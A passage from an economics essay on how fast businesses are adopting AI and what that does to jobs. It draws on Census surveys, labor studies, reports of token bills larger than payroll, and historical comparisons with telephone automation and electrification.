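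Regulation can slow adoption or speed it up. AT&T needed regulators' approval to change its prices, and newspapers and Congress scrutinized the loss of operators' jobs. But electrification sped up after power companies largely escaped regulation by town governments and could build regional networks. Health care is strictly regulated, but it is not behind on simple uses of AI. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, based on Census Bureau data, shows that 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in late September 2026, compared with 24.6% of all businesses. However, these figures count a clinic that uses AI to write letters the same as one that uses it to diagnose patients. Liability is likely to slow the adoption of AI more for diagnosis than for letters, since a clinic that may have to pay for a machine's mistakes has good reason to keep a doctor checking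 its work.

Buyers may also wait because prices are falling. Manuelli and Seshadri include this in the cost of owning a tractor for a year:

> yearly cost = price today − resale value in a year ÷ (1 + interest rate)

At 5% interest, owning a $1,000 tractor that doesn't wear out costs $48 for a year if tractor prices stay steady. If next year's tractors are 20% cheaper, the used one will sell for only $800, and owning it for the year costs $238. Hanson's model treats falling computer prices the same way.

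Firms that pay for AI by the token avoid this loss because they own no machine, but they can still lose money by setting up AI too soon. Suppose connecting AI to a company's systems costs $100,000 today and saves $30,000 a year. The project would pay for itself in three years and four months. But if better models will cut the setup cost to $50,000 next year, waiting saves $50,000 on setup and gives up $30,000 in savings, so the company should wait even though AI is already the cheaper choice. Rapid progress therefore brings the crossing date closer but also gives some buyers a reason to delay adoption beyond it.

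### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% had used it to produce goods or services, and by October 2025 about 10% had. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, so later figures are not comparable with earlier ones. Under the new wording, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026. If it keeps rising by the same number of points a year, half of all businesses will be using AI in late 2029.

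Large firms are ahead in adopting AI, as they were with telephone switches. A chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49.

Other surveys find far more use. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69% said their firms used AI. Part of the difference is probably because the Census Bureau's survey includes many very small businesses and covers only a two-week period. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, so a large share of firms can use AI without using it much.

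Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) comes closer than any of these figures to measuring whether machines do work that people used to do. Ipsos (2026) carried out the survey in July, asking employed American adults about ten kinds of work task. Of the 1,106 who answered, 20% said AI now did at least one task that they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. Depending on the kind of task, between 25% and 57% of the people who do it used AI for it.

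This is direct evidence that AI replaces some paid human work, and can do so without a decision by management. It doesn't show how much work shifted to AI. Someone who stopped asking a colleague for one chart a month counts the same as someone who stopped hiring a translator. The colleague may also have spent the time on something else.

### Jobs and wages

Businesses report that AI has had almost no effect on employment. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares two rounds of a Census question about how AI had changed the number of people a business employs. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% reported an increase and 2.6% a decrease. Two years later, the figures were 2.3% and 2.0%, and 95.7% reported no change. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues also saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by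 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

Esposito and Zhang looked for AI's effect on employment in government records of jobs gained and lost in 72 industries. If AI were replacing workers, employers in the industries most exposed to language models should have cut more jobs. Between late 2022 and early 2026, workplaces that had existed before ChatGPT lost jobs equal to 13.6% of 2019 employment, but new workplaces added more than that. In industries with one standard deviation more exposure, these older workplaces lost 1.1 percentage points more, but the standard error was 1.9 points, so the true difference could easily be zero. New workplaces in exposed industries did not add more jobs either.

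Esposito and Zhang stress that the result is consistent both with AI having had no effect on payrolls and with AI spreading too slowly for an effect to be visible yet. In their model, making AI 50% more efficient overnight cuts paid hours by 4.6%, which would have shown up in the records. If the same gain spreads over seven years, hours fall by at most 0.23% and then recover. The evidence therefore counts strongly against a sudden, large replacement of workers, but it provides little information about a slow one.

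Studies of particular workers disagree more. Esposito and Zhang summarize the main ones:

- Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours in Danish records, and could rule out any larger than 2% two years after adoption.
- Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell 16% relative to other workers.
- The workforce data firm Revelio Labs, repeating that comparison with online profiles, put the gap at 20% for the youngest workers and 7% for all ages by August 2026. It also found that firms using AI were adding staff faster than others.
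- Chen, Srinivasan and Zakerinia found that job postings for routine work fell 13% after ChatGPT appeared, while those for analytical, technical and creative work rose 20%.

These findings can all be true, because an employer who expects to need fewer junior staff can stop hiring before dismissing anyone, which hurts young applicants first and barely changes total employment. The American comparisons are better evidence of the pattern than of its cause, because the pandemic recovery also ended in the years since 2022.

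Total employment in an occupation can rise while machines replace people, as it did among telephone operators. In 1920 the American telephone industry employed roughly 140,000 operators. By 1930 machines had taken over almost a third of AT&T's network, but the number of calls had grown so much that the industry employed nearly 190,000 operators. When a city changed to dial, the number of its operators fell by nearly half, usually all at once. A forecaster who looked only at total employment would have missed these losses.

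Young women entering the labor market afterward found other work, mostly in offices and services. But Feigenbaum and Gross found in *Answering the Call of Automation* that the operators themselves were more likely to have lower-paying jobs or no job ten years later.

### When the AI bill is higher than the payroll

In spring 2026, several reports seemed to show that machine labor was expensive. Landymore (2026) collected them in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, under a headline saying that agents cost more than human workers, but the original reports support a weaker claim.

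The best-known example comes from an Axios article of April 26, in which Bryan Catanzaro, who heads applied deep learning at Nvidia, said his team's computing cost was "far beyond the costs of the employees". He was talking about computing in general, not about agents. A team that develops AI needs a lot of computing for training and experiments, so its bill would probably be high even if nobody used a coding agent.

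The *New York Times* article of March 20 is more relevant because it quotes a software engineer in Stockholm, Max Linder, who said he probably spent more than his salary on Anthropic's Claude. Landymore, apparently drawing on the same article, mentions users with token bills above $150,000 a month. The Information reported that Uber's engineers had already used up the company's AI budget for 2026. This shows that Uber underestimated how much its engineers would use AI, but not what the resulting code was worth.

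These bills compare AI spending with the pay of the people who use it, whereas the cost ratio compares it with what people would charge for the same work. The two are related:

> AI bill ÷ users' pay = cost ratio × (human hours the AI's work would take ÷ hours the users work)

If agents cost 3% as much as people, the bill for agents equals the payroll of their users when the agents do 33 times as many hours of work as those users. At Ord's $120 an hour, an engineer costs $19,200 a month, so a $150,000 bill is nearly eight times that. At a 3% cost ratio, it would buy the work of 260 engineers.

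Few people could find useful work for 260 engineers or check their work. Some of this spending was surely waste. Landymore describes engineers competing to use the most tokens, and reports that Meta's performance reviews depend partly on how much AI employees use. These users are also far from typical. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI cost only about 4% as much as the developers.

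A company can profit from spending more on AI than on staff. Suppose a developer costs $19,200 a month and produces work worth $30,000. If $25,000 worth of agents raises the value of that work to $70,000, the company's gain rises from $10,800 to $25,800, even though the AI costs more than the developer. Nobody has lost a job, and the company would have been wrong to cap its AI spending at the developer's pay.

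A company may also pay for speed. If spending an extra $100,000 on tokens lets it release a product a month early, that cost should be compared with a month of sales, and hiring more people might not have sped up the work. Other spending is experimental. A firm that tries agents on everything will waste money on many tasks, but it learns which ones they can do, and can then adopt them faster later.

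High bills are therefore weak evidence that the crossing date is either earlier or later. They do show that demand for machine work can grow well beyond the amount of work its users did before. Forecasts based only on replacing existing jobs omit this growth.

### Will the next lag be shorter?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI models, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. People and organizations change their habits slowly, however fast the models improve. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, because developers have to prove that a system is reliable in real use. One of their main examples of slow adoption is factory electrification. They also warn against measuring adoption by the number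 of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that many companies would skip the weaker AI models and quickly adopt agents that work like remote employees once these existed. Such an agent would join a company, read its messages and documents, and use the same software as everyone else. Aschenbrenner expected quick adoption because companies already know how to take on a new colleague, whereas they have to rearrange their work to get much out of a chatbot. He thought the economic effect could therefore arrive suddenly.

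AT&T's mechanical switches needed new telephones, numbers and directories because they could not process spoken requests for an exchange by name. A voice agent could have handled those requests at the old switchboard. In Feigenbaum and Gross's model, a machine that works with the existing tasks as smoothly as a person does loses no matching benefit, so a firm can automate one task without changing the rest. With the numbers used earlier, automating only the central task with such a machine would lower the cost from 0.85 to 0.75 instead of raising it to 0.90.

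But replacing one person at a time may capture only part of the gain, just as factory owners got only part of the benefit of electricity when they used an electric motor to turn the old shafts. An agent that writes reports ten times as fast is of limited use if managers still approve them at a monthly meeting. Like a new colleague, an agent also needs knowledge that nobody has written down, although a company that teaches it to one agent can copy it to all the others. Somebody also has to answer for the agent's mistakes, so people will keep reviewing its work until it is very reliable. The argument for remote-employee agents is stronger for the first wave of replacement than for the reorganization that follows.

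The measured speed of AI adoption depends on the starting date. Esposito and Zhang count from the first usable product, which for generative AI they take to be GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, 45% of employed Americans used generative AI for their jobs. The internet reached 42% six years after it opened to business in 1995, while personal computers took 16 years to reach 46%. By this measure, AI is spreading about as fast as the internet did.

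However, GPT-2 was of little use to most workers. Counting from the product that made each technology popular, AI took three and a half years from ChatGPT to reach 45% adoption, and personal computers took 12 years from the IBM PC to reach 46%. Starting from the popular product is a fairer way to measure how fast people take up something useful, though neither count measures how quickly firms reorganize.

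New firms could shorten the lag because they have no old procedures to protect. Like a factory owner starting from nothing, they can design every job around what AI does well. Some evidence suggests that AI encourages people to start firms. Esposito and Zhang cite one study in which the number of new firms rose by more than 10% in industries where AI can help most with starting a business, and another that found an increase of about 20% in industries more exposed to AI. The new firms in the second study were smaller than usual.

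New firms take longer to grow than to enter a market. American firms that hired their first employees in 1978 or later accounted for 42% of jobs by 1998, a period when computers spread through the economy. Much of that share came from ordinary business turnover, so it is a rough guide to how long new firms take to replace old ones. Firms built around AI might grow faster, because they can add computing more easily than staff. Their share of employment would then understate their share of output, and an old company could lose its customers to them long before it decided to replace its own workers.
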